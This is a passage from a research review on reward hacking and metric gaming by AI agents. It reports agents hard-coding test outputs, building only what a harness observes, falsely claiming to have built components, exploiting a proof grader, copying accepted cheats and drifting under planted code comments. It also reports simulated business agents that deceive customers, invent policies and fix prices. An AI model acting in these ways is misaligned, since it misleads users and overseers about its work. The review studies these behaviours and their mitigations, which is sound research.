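Longer runs were more likely to include at least one exploit, but that would happen even if the agents' tendency to exploit never changed. An agent with a constant 4 percent chance of exploiting in each round would have done so at least once in 34 percent of runs by round 10 and in 71 percent by round 30. To find out whether repeated demands make an agent more likely to exploit, researchers would have to compare the chance of a first exploit in early and late rounds, counting only runs with no earlier exploit.

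Chen and colleagues did vary the user's tone, using four models on three tasks, with one run for each combination:

| User's tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit | Private performance (ranked from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 25% | 19.7 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 58% | 8.2 | 0.44 |
| Insistent | 75% | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 42% | 12.2 | 0.31 |

Agents took the shortcut earlier when users made insistent demands, and their private results were worse. Each row covers only 12 runs, and the apparent improvement from insistent to abusive users is a difference of four runs, so it may be due to chance.

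The wording of the task had a larger effect. Under the standard instructions, all 12 runs exploited the public answers. A reminder that these answers were for evaluation reduced this to nine runs, and an explicit ban on using them reduced it to one. The agents could therefore usually work honestly, but they didn't treat the ban as implied. In the training experiments described earlier, permitting gaming limited its spread to other behavior. A ban carries less risk of such spread when the weights are fixed, because the agent learns nothing that outlasts the conversation.

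### Pressure from the workspace

An agent can also drift when nobody gives it a score. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a standing instruction that favored one value over another, followed by 12 programming tasks in random order. In one experiment, the agent had to make payment software fast by relying on a stored login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. The code included comments in favor of the opposite approach, ranging in tone from a colleague's friendly tip to a legal warning.

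The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on three conflicts: efficiency against security, convenience against security, and usefulness of data against privacy. They ran each conflict in both directions, with and without the comments, ten times per model. After each task, a program checked whether the new code broke the instruction.

Violations tended to become more common over the 12 tasks, especially when the comments were present. When GPT-5 mini was instructed to favor efficiency and the comments argued for security, it was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task. When the instruction favored security and the comments argued for efficiency, it rarely broke the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 also broke instructions when comments argued for privacy, or for security over convenience. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted little in most of the experiments,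 but it broke an instruction to protect privacy when comments argued that fuller data would be more useful.

There was no measure to raise and therefore no proxy gap, so this drift is neither gaming nor neglect. It may not always be harmful. In the convenience experiments, an agent broke its instruction by refusing to write passwords into the code, which many users would welcome. But anyone who can add comments to the code could steer the agent away from what its user asked for.

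Because the order of the tasks was random, the rise can't be due to harder tasks coming later. But the comments the agent had read and the violations it had committed accumulated together, and either could make the next violation more likely. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to separate causes. One way to separate these two would be to stop adding comments after the sixth task. If violations kept rising, the agent's accumulated context would be enough to sustain the drift, but if they fell, the drift would depend on new comments.

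### Code built on earlier code

When an agent spends many rounds on one program, a poor design in an early version can constrain every later one. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group results, while a hidden test requires both in one query. The proxy gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

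The researchers used OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source agent OpenCode, which they ran with several other models. A separate search program called the agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code to develop next. In most settings the agents passed nearly all of the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's gap, for example, was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method.

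Larger programs had larger gaps. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap started about 27 points higher for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only 21 percent of the variation. This result compares tasks of different sizes, so it doesn't show that the gap grows as an agent works on one task.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that label is too broad. An agent can fail hidden tests because it gamed the visible ones, because it neglected what those didn't cover, or because it wasn't capable of passing them. The researchers inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not share information. For this reason, one database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

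They also added combined tests to the visible set, which helps distinguish neglect from inability. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could combine the features once its score depended on it. That is good evidence of neglect, though the task has only 11 hidden tests and the improvement is about three of them. On a task to build a C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely moved, which suggests that the agents found the combinations too hard. Inability would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps.

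Another compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision outside the benchmark, is a clearer case of neglect. Its developers had relied on a well-known collection of more than 900 valid C programs, all of which it compiled correctly. On the SpecBench task, it passed 98 percent of the visible tests and 83 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the original collection did not include.

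The clearest case of gaming came from a Codex run on the same task. The agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it produced a program that did no compiling and instead stored the expected results of the visible tests. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the fake compiler because its visible score was higher, much as selecting for output was enough to discard the more honest work in the simulation of competing labs.

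Zhao and colleagues measured the gap after each search step and found that longer searches widened it in some settings but not in all. The typical gap never closed. For Codex and Claude Code, it started small and rose in the later steps, and the gap in the worst runs often widened too. The gap stayed flatter under a search method that developed a single line of versions and always kept the best one so far.

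*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier paper by the same team, reports a stronger trend. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up 43 pieces of code that run on graphics chips. The measure was the speed of each piece alone, and the held-out measure was the speed of a full training job that used it. The agents had improved the measure without improving the held-out measure on 26.4 percent of the tasks after 10 steps, and on 57.8 percent after 100 steps.

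The figures suggest that growth slowed, although the paper describes it as compounding. The share must have started at zero, because nothing had improved before the first step. It then rose by about 2.6 points per step over the first 10 steps and about 0.35 points per step over the next 90. The gap on an individual task could still have compounded, but the share doesn't measure that because it counts tasks regardless of the size of their gaps.

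The team also had the agents pause at random steps to review their own history for signs of gaming. Reviewing after a random 15 percent of steps reduced the rate of gaming on these tasks by 17 points, but reviewing after 10 or 20 percent did not reduce it. There is no obvious reason why only the middle rate should work, so the result may be partly due to chance. When the agents instead reviewed their work after every improvement in the score, gaming fell by 19 points on the graphics-chip tasks but rose by 21 points on a set of scheduling and packing problems.

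### A perfect score and an unused library

An agent can pass every test and still fail to deliver the product. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive table for web pages as a library of components that other programmers can reuse. The original was written for the web framework React, and the new version had to work in Angular, another framework. The measure was a set of 222 tests of the table's behavior.

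The tests ran on a demonstration page because a library does nothing visible until a page uses it. The agent could therefore pass them with code that existed only on that page. As a held-out measure, the researchers checked whether the page relied on the library for four features: selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each made three attempts under three conditions. In one, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other two, they could run the tests but not read the test code, and one of these included a warning to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal.

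| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed (of 222) | Features bypassing the library (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 0 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 0 |
| Yes, with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 0 |
| Yes, with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 161–222 | 6 |
| Yes, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 4 |
| Yes, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 221–222 | 10 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. With the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those the page bypassed the library for at least one feature. Of the 20 bypassed features, 12 had working library code that the page never used, and the other eight had no working version in the library. One GPT-5.5 run produced no library at all, although its closing message listed the components it had supposedly built.

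To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns. In a GPT-5.5 run where the page bypassed that code, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run where the page used the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It delivered a genuine library with about as many faults as the libraries from agents without access, so access alone was not enough to distort the work.

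Ma and colleagues distinguish their finding from reward hacking because the tests were accurate and a proper library would have passed them all. But code that exists only on the demonstration page raises the score without giving the user a reusable feature, so it fits the earlier definition of metric gaming. Ma and colleagues also quote one agent's plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, at least in that run.

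Claude neglected other parts of the job when it had access to the tests, even in runs where the library worked. Each of the three Claude runs without access included the file needed to publish the library and at least ten sets of the agent's own tests. None of the six runs with access included either. Four of those six had a fully working library, so a user might reasonably prefer them anyway. With the warning, Claude passed every test and bypassed nothing, a large improvement over working without the tests.

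The agents could run the tests as often as they liked, and one ran them 114 times, but the researchers checked the library only after each agent had finished. The experiment therefore shows a gap at the end, but not whether it appeared early or grew over time. An agent might have planned from the start to put everything on the page, or it might have begun with a library and abandoned it while fixing failed tests.

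### A simulated year in business

Software tests cover a narrow range of behavior. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the AI safety company Andon Labs, gave agents a broader job, measured only by profit. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes how 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, each ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. They started with $500 and a few snacks, and had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with complaints. The instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

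The researchers had no held-out score for how well the agents treated customers. Instead, they read the agents' messages and reasoning logs. These can show what an agent did and often why, but they can't be used to calculate the gap in points between the measured score and a held-out one.

Refunds were the clearest case of neglect. The agents weighed requests carefully at first, but later dismissed most of them, often without review. The simulation charged each agent $2 a day plus a fee for the text it processed, so thinking about a refund reduced profit even if the agent then refused it. This fits the models of effort, but the behavior also changed over time within a single run. Harvard Gazette gives no month-by-month figures, so the agents could have changed gradually or switched all at once to a cheaper habit.

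Some agents went beyond neglect and invented company policies to avoid accepting returns, or told customers that defects were normal variation. In runs where four agents shared a market, some agreed with rivals to fix prices. Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate, and the reasoning logs support this in the sense that the agents connected their choices to profit.

Whether it was also gaming depends on what the owner wanted. An owner who asked for maximum profit and set no limits literally got what they asked for. But few owners would want fraud, and an agent that had learned ordinary business norms would know that. A useful follow-up would add an explicit rule against deceiving customers, since banning the shortcut worked so well in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If the agents obeyed the rule all year, the problem would lie mostly in incomplete instructions, whereas obeying it in January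 but not in December would be drift.

Newer models still behave this way. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported on a competitive version of the simulation, in which Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating bids from suppliers. An owner who checked only the balance would have seen a success.

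## Experiments on how metric gaming spreads between agents

Developers increasingly give a job to a group of agents that share code, notes and messages. A single agent's shortcut can persist because the agent rereads its own earlier work. In a group, other agents read that work too, so the shortcut can spread through the group.

### An exploit in a shared library

Google DeepMind came across this while studying how agents collaborate. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agents could post on a bulletin board, send messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grader accepted. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that the organizers would detect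 cheating and give no credit for it.

After 57 minutes the group had genuinely solved 37 of the conjectures. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it get credit without proving anything. Its false proof went into the library, and other agents worked out the method from it. Within 27 minutes the group had credit for all 34 remaining conjectures, and the spread ended because none were left. If none of those 34 proofs was genuine, the proxy gap rose from zero to 48 percentage points in that time.

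Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, nine without hesitation and five after first refusing. Another 24 raised alarms, and 62 never noticed the exploit, so 37 percent of the 38 agents that knew about it used it. The 14 that cheated averaged more than two false proofs each, so the rapid growth in false proofs came partly from a few agents cheating repeatedly, not only from more agents starting to cheat.

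*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes why the hesitant agents gave in. Some saw false proofs pass the grader and stay in the library, and concluded that the warning was a bluff. The rules also closed a problem permanently once any agent had credit for it, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a real proof and then lose the problem to a trivial false one.

The agents that objected filed bug reports, posted public warnings and in some cases stopped working, but the spread continued. Nobody monitored the feedback channel during the run, and as Clark notes, the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

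The Next Web reports that the behavior recurred in independent runs. But the library, the grader's approval and the race for credit were present together, so the case study can't show how much each contributed.

### Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat

Controlled experiments can separate these influences. Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it took part in. Most agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

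Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Any program that passed the faulty test counted as a cheat.

Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round the record was still empty, yet 33 percent cheated. The cause was a single sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it.

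In later rounds, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This contrast probably exaggerates the effect of exposure. Nobody assigned these agents at random to see a cheat. They saw one because their teammates had already cheated, and a problem that tempts one agent is likely to tempt the next. A later experiment avoids the difficulty, because Vaid chose what the record contained:

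| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | With one accepted cheat | With three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, and most of it comes from the first cheat. Pooling ten comparisons, Vaid estimates that seeing an accepted cheat multiplies the odds of cheating by 119, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 72 to 197. An increase of that size would raise a cheating rate of 10 percent to about 93 percent.

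An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns a working method and gets a sign that the method is allowed. To separate these two effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the label was "accepted", 96 percent of agents copied the cheat. This fell to 68 percent when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

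Permission affects whether agents copy a method, but many will copy it when shown only the method, at least on problems where no honest program can pass. Agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its behavior, so Vaid gives the label experiments more weight.

One result fits the permission account badly. In the first experiment, showing single agents a working cheat raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, and telling them it came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. How the cheat was written may have mattered more. In another experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by an agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters.

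The social setting also seems less important than one might assume from the word "teammate". All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 still copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. The second condition resembles a single agent building on its own work.

### Which models copy, and why some don't

In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model and two small open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

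*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports a quite different ranking. The researchers, at Meta and Duke University, started with two small open models, based on Qwen and Gemma, that had learned to game a flawed grader during training. They gave 14 other models examples of code from these two that had passed the grader, and the 14 models then solved different programming tasks. The researchers counted a submission as gamed if it contained a known way of bypassing the tests, passed the flawed grader and failed a stricter one, which served as the held-out measure. They inspected 400 such submissions by hand, and all were genuine cases of gaming.

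In a separate experiment, the Qwen-based agent wrote a plan in ordinary language, and another model had one attempt at carrying it out. The results for eight of the models were:

| Model | Gamed after five examples from the Qwen agent | Gamed after five examples from the Gemma agent | Gamed when following the Qwen agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 15% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 28% | 13% |
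| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 14% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 12% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 16% |

The Qwen agent's method spread more easily because it looked like ordinary supporting code that a programmer might reuse, whereas the Gemma agent's method had no visible connection to the task.

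Llama-3.3-70B never copied the trick from either set of five examples, but it gamed 16 percent of tasks when a plan spelled out the method. It therefore failed to copy because it did not recognize the trick or could not reproduce it, not because it refused to use it. Hu and colleagues point out that a model has to be both able and willing to copy. A low rate in a weak model is therefore little evidence of how it would behave if it were more capable.

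GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so inability is a poor explanation for its apparent resistance to gaming the grader. When its first attempt failed and the researchers let it revise its code using the grader's error messages, it gamed the grader at least once in 15 percent of those tasks after three examples and in 25 percent after ten. Its apparent resistance may come mostly from not needing the shortcut.

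That could explain part of the conflict between the two studies. In Vaid's problems honest code always fails, so an OpenAI model that turns to shortcuts after failing would take them constantly. For the Claude models, the instructions may matter more. Vaid explicitly banned cheating and gave agents the option of reporting the problem instead. Hu and colleagues' instructions to the copying models did neither, and presented the examples as work that had passed the grader. An explicit ban also made a large difference when a single agent was under pressure to raise its public score.

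The two studies also tested different model versions. Claude Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7, so Opus 5.5 may continue that trend. Opus 5.5 reported the flaw every time, so it could notice it. Nobody has tested the same versions in both settings, so neither study supports a general ranking of the companies' models yet.

### When copying grows from agent to agent

A high copying rate doesn't by itself mean that gaming will grow. If agents copy half of the gamed code they see but also write a lot of honest code, the next agents will see mostly honest examples, and the gaming may die out.

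Hu and colleagues tested this with chains of six agents running on the same model. Each agent read a few passing submissions from the one before it and then wrote its own. Only the first agent saw work from the original gaming model. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the gamed ones along the chain.

Gaming often persisted on hard tasks, meaning those a given model failed at least half the time when working alone. Gaming with the Gemma agent's method increased along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents whether each agent read three, five or ten examples.

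*Theorem 5.1* in the paper explains when a small amount of gaming will grow. It defines a propagation factor

R = kθ / u

where k is the number of examples each agent reads, θ is the chance that the agent games the grader when exactly one example is gamed, and u is the chance that it passes without gaming when none is.

The formula follows from counting what the next agent produces. Let x be the share of passing submissions that are gamed. If x is small, an agent that picks k examples at random has a chance of about kx of getting a gamed one, and if it gets one, it games the grader with probability θ. The agent therefore games a share of about kθx of its attempts and passes without gaming on a share of about u. Dividing the first share by the second gives the new share of passing submissions that are gamed, about Rx.

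The paper doesn't report θ and u separately, so this example uses hypothetical values of k = 5, θ = 0.12 and u = 0.3, and assumes that 1 percent of passing submissions are gamed. In 1,000 attempts, about 50 agents see a gamed example and 6 of them copy it. Another 300 attempts pass without gaming. The gamed share roughly doubles to 6 out of 306, or about 2 percent, which matches R = 2. If the tasks are easier and u is 0.8, the gamed share is 6 out of 806, or 0.7 percent. R is then 0.75, and gaming dies out even though agents are just as willing to copy.

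The proxy gap in these chains is the share of attempts that pass only because of gaming. While gaming is rare, each agent's gap is about R times the previous agent's, so R works as a carry-over factor. The theorem assumes that agents never game the grader without having seen an example, which means setting s, the new gap added in each round, to zero in the recurrence introduced at the start.

R has a narrower meaning than r, however. It describes only early spread, since the gamed share can't exceed 100 percent. An R below 1 guarantees decline only from a small starting share, because several gamed examples together may sway an agent that would have ignored one. Gaming that starts out common could therefore still grow.

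Hu and colleagues estimate R at 3.40 (95 percent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks with five examples, when the gamed example includes a comment justifying the trick. At that rate, a gamed share of 2 percent would pass 20 percent after two agents. Without the comment, R was below 1. It was also below 1 for the same model on the full set of tasks, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets. Gaming grew or shrank along the chains as these estimates predicted.

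This is better evidence of compounding than anything in the training experiments, where no carry-over factor clearly exceeded 1. It comes from one model on tasks the model often fails, which limits how far it generalizes.

The comments are perhaps the most worrying part. As the gamed code passed along the Gemini chains, justifications in the comments became more common and more persuasive, as judged by another model. The later version also led Qwen3-235B to game more often. It gamed 12 percent of its submissions after five examples from the Gemma agent and 67 percent after five from the sixth Gemini agent in a chain. GPT-5.5 still gamed only about 2 percent.

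Selection is a plausible reason. Agents more readily copy code that comes with a convincing excuse, so the excuse reaches more successors, much as careless methods spread among simulated labs without anyone intending it. Selection also means that R can rise during the spread. The theorem assumes R is fixed, but the researchers also prove a result that allows agents' responses to change.

They then tested the formula by mixing correct solutions into the candidates for the next agent to read, using the Gemini chains on hard tasks. The formula predicted that gaming would start to decline once correct solutions made up about 53 percent of the candidates. Gaming grew when none were added, persisted at 36 percent, and declined at 53 and 69 percent. At 69 percent, all three chains had stopped passing on gamed code by the third agent. Each condition had only three chains, but the result came close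 to a specific prediction.

### Growth in a network

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, a structure closer to most organizations than a chain is. Each agent saw the unlabeled code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted honest agents always submitted correct code, which failed the faulty test. The other 191 agents could choose whether to cheat.

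In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents when links were random and 26 percent when neighbors were linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

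The rise works out at about 40 percent per round. Most of the early cheats probably began independently, since 11 percent of 191 agents is about 21 and the planted cheater had only six neighbors, so the rise should not be read as a carry-over factor of 1.4. A separate experiment suggests why agents began cheating independently. When they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, although none of the code in view was a cheat, and no agents cheated when the record was empty. Some of the growth in the networks may therefore be new cheating prompted by visible failure (s in the recurrence) rather than cheating passed on by neighbors (r).

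Vaid also ran networks on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The paper counts agents once per round, so the totals imply about 764 agents in four separate networks, rather than a follow-up task for agents that had already cheated. Under the same design, cheating spread on one problem and never occurred on the other, and Vaid does not explain the difference.

Two problems are too few to show which outcome is more typical. There is strong evidence from many problems that a single accepted cheat influences agents who read it, but the evidence that cheating then spreads through a large organization comes from only one problem.

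### What keeps it going

As in the single-agent experiments, gaming could persist only through something the agents read. Vaid tested how well it carries over to a new task. Agents first worked on a problem whose record showed an accepted cheat, then moved to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70 percent of these agents cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty.

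Little of what the first agent had picked up got into its notes. When a fresh agent took over with only those notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The difference fell from 38 points to 7, which could easily be chance with 168 agents in each group.

A shared memory that stores the code itself preserves much more. Hu and colleagues had a gaming agent and a normal agent solve the same 12 tasks one after another. They added both agents' submissions and the grader's verdicts to a memory that the normal agent could consult. When paired with the Qwen agent, Claude Opus 4.7 gamed 29 percent of its submissions, Qwen3-235B gamed 16 percent and GPT-5.5 gamed none. The DeepMind library also stored the full method, but it admitted only work that the grader had approved.

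The grader's approval can also determine which agent gets the work. In another of Hu and colleagues' experiments, a coordinating agent read four coders' past code and pass rates, then assigned each task to one of them. Several models in the coordinating role chose the gaming coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same coder, even when the researchers removed all information about the coders' size and cost.

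If the team shares its code, each extra task the coordinator gives the gaming coder adds gamed examples for the other agents to read, even if the coordinator games nothing itself. This could raise the propagation factor, but the researchers measured the assignments, not their effect on later copying.

Agents are also more likely to copy gamed work when no honest attempt passes. Hu and colleagues asked an agent to combine four coders' attempts into a final answer, using their code and test results. On tasks where the gaming coder passed and none of the three honest coders did, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a gamed answer 35 percent of the time when the four attempts included the Qwen agent's, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 43 percent of the time when they included the Gemma agent's. When at least one honest coder also passed, the rate was below 1 percent for every model.

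### What stops it

Honest solutions are the most reliable remedy in these experiments, but a developer can't always supply them. Vaid's problems have no honest solutions, so the best a team can do is admit that the test is broken. Adding a note to the record that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86 to 44 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 61 to 32 percent for gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95 to 81 percent for gpt-5.6-luna.

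Warnings from other agents can greatly reduce cheating if they come early. When the cheat had no label, a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a later experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them.

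Most of a warning's effect disappears when the record labels the cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled and 82 percent when it was labeled as accepted. This is probably one reason the alarms in the DeepMind experiment had so little effect, since the grader had already approved the false proofs by the time anyone objected. Where a warning appears may matter too. An honest agent's note in the record, placed above its own code, made almost no difference: 78 of 84 agents still copied, compared with 81 without the note.

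Cheating can still spread after a cheat is rejected if other agents can read it. Vaid had an AI reviewer check submissions, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it later cheated.

A reviewer that keeps rejected work out of view should do better. Hu and colleagues show how good it has to be. If it approves gamed submissions with probability a and other passing submissions with probability b, the propagation factor becomes

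R × a / b

With R at 3.40, a small amount of gaming dies out only if the reviewer is less than 29 percent as likely to approve gamed work as other work. At the top of the confidence interval, where R is 6.34, the threshold is 16 percent. Being equally strict with all work does not help, because rejecting half of all submissions at random leaves the ratio between the two approval rates unchanged. The reviewer also should not see the original grader's verdict, because most of the AI reviewers that the researchers tested let through more gamed code when they knew it had passed.

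Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Hidden tests without the grader's flaw would have kept the false proofs out of DeepMind's library. Reversing an acceptance is a weaker safeguard, since 68 percent of agents still copied a cheat after an audit had reversed its acceptance.

Nobody has yet tested whether deleting a cheat from the shared record stops the spread. Deletion should protect agents that arrive later, but it would do less for those that have already read the cheat. 70 percent of such agents cheated again on a new problem, even with nothing in the record to copy. Ending their conversations and handing the work to fresh agents is more promising.

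## Field studies of deployed ranking, prediction and chat systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers could choose the grader, plant a cheat or hand the work to fresh agents. Researchers can seldom do this with a system that millions of people already use, so they rely on three main kinds of evidence. An audit compares the system's output with a better measure of the true goal, usually at one point in time. A randomized experiment changes the system for some users and measures the effects over days or months. Company documents, leaked or published, record what staff saw and believed, and sometimes describe tests that no outsider could run. Most of these studies were not designed to show whether a distortion grew over many rounds.

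### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a widely used example, which a news report in the AI Incident Database attributes to Optum. By industry estimates, software of this type scores about 200 million people a year.

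The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of a patient's care the next year. Predicted cost was a proxy for the true goal, which was to find the patients who most needed care. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent of scores for the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

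Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions, the outcome it was built to predict, and the patients' later medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia than White patients with the same score.

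The algorithm forecast costs accurately but understated how sick Black patients were, even though it did not use race. Checking its forecasts against actual costs would have missed this, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system.

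The distortion here is a form of neglect rather than gaming, because an untreated illness adds nothing to the measure. Medical records, used as the held-out measure, exposed the distortion.

The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome to predict. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each one scored highest:

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
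|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. That group also accounted for more of the total illness, but less of the spending.

The paper's best-known estimate is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The estimate comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses to replace healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. A working algorithm has to predict illness from past claims, and none of the three algorithms came close to 46.5 percent. The estimate is therefore a good indication of the disparity's size, but it overstates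 what a new prediction target would achieve.

Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled in the program. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, a difference well within chance, while choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9 percent.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Together they tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Black patients' excess of chronic conditions over White patients with the same scores fell by 84 percent, from 48,772 to 7,758. Because the test used existing records, it shows that the new target ranked patients more fairly, but not whether patients received better care.

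The study didn't measure growth over time. Its evidence is consistent with a gap that reappears every year because the target and the unequal access stay the same, and doesn't suggest that the gap compounds. A loop like the one in predictive policing could form if patients in the program saw doctors more often, ran up higher recorded costs and kept their high scores, while recorded costs stayed low for patients outside it. But the program enrolled only 1.3 percent of the sample, and the researchers' checks ruled out a large effect of the program on the health measures they used.

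### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Publishers and politicians tailor what they write to a feed's ranking algorithm. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses leaked company documents to describe what happened after Facebook changed its News Feed in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family, citing research that suggested passive viewing was worse for their well-being. The documents also show a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually leave.

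The announced goal was stronger relationships and greater well-being, and the proxy was a score for "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. Before those multipliers, ten significant comments counted for more than 250 likes, whether the comments were friendly or hostile.

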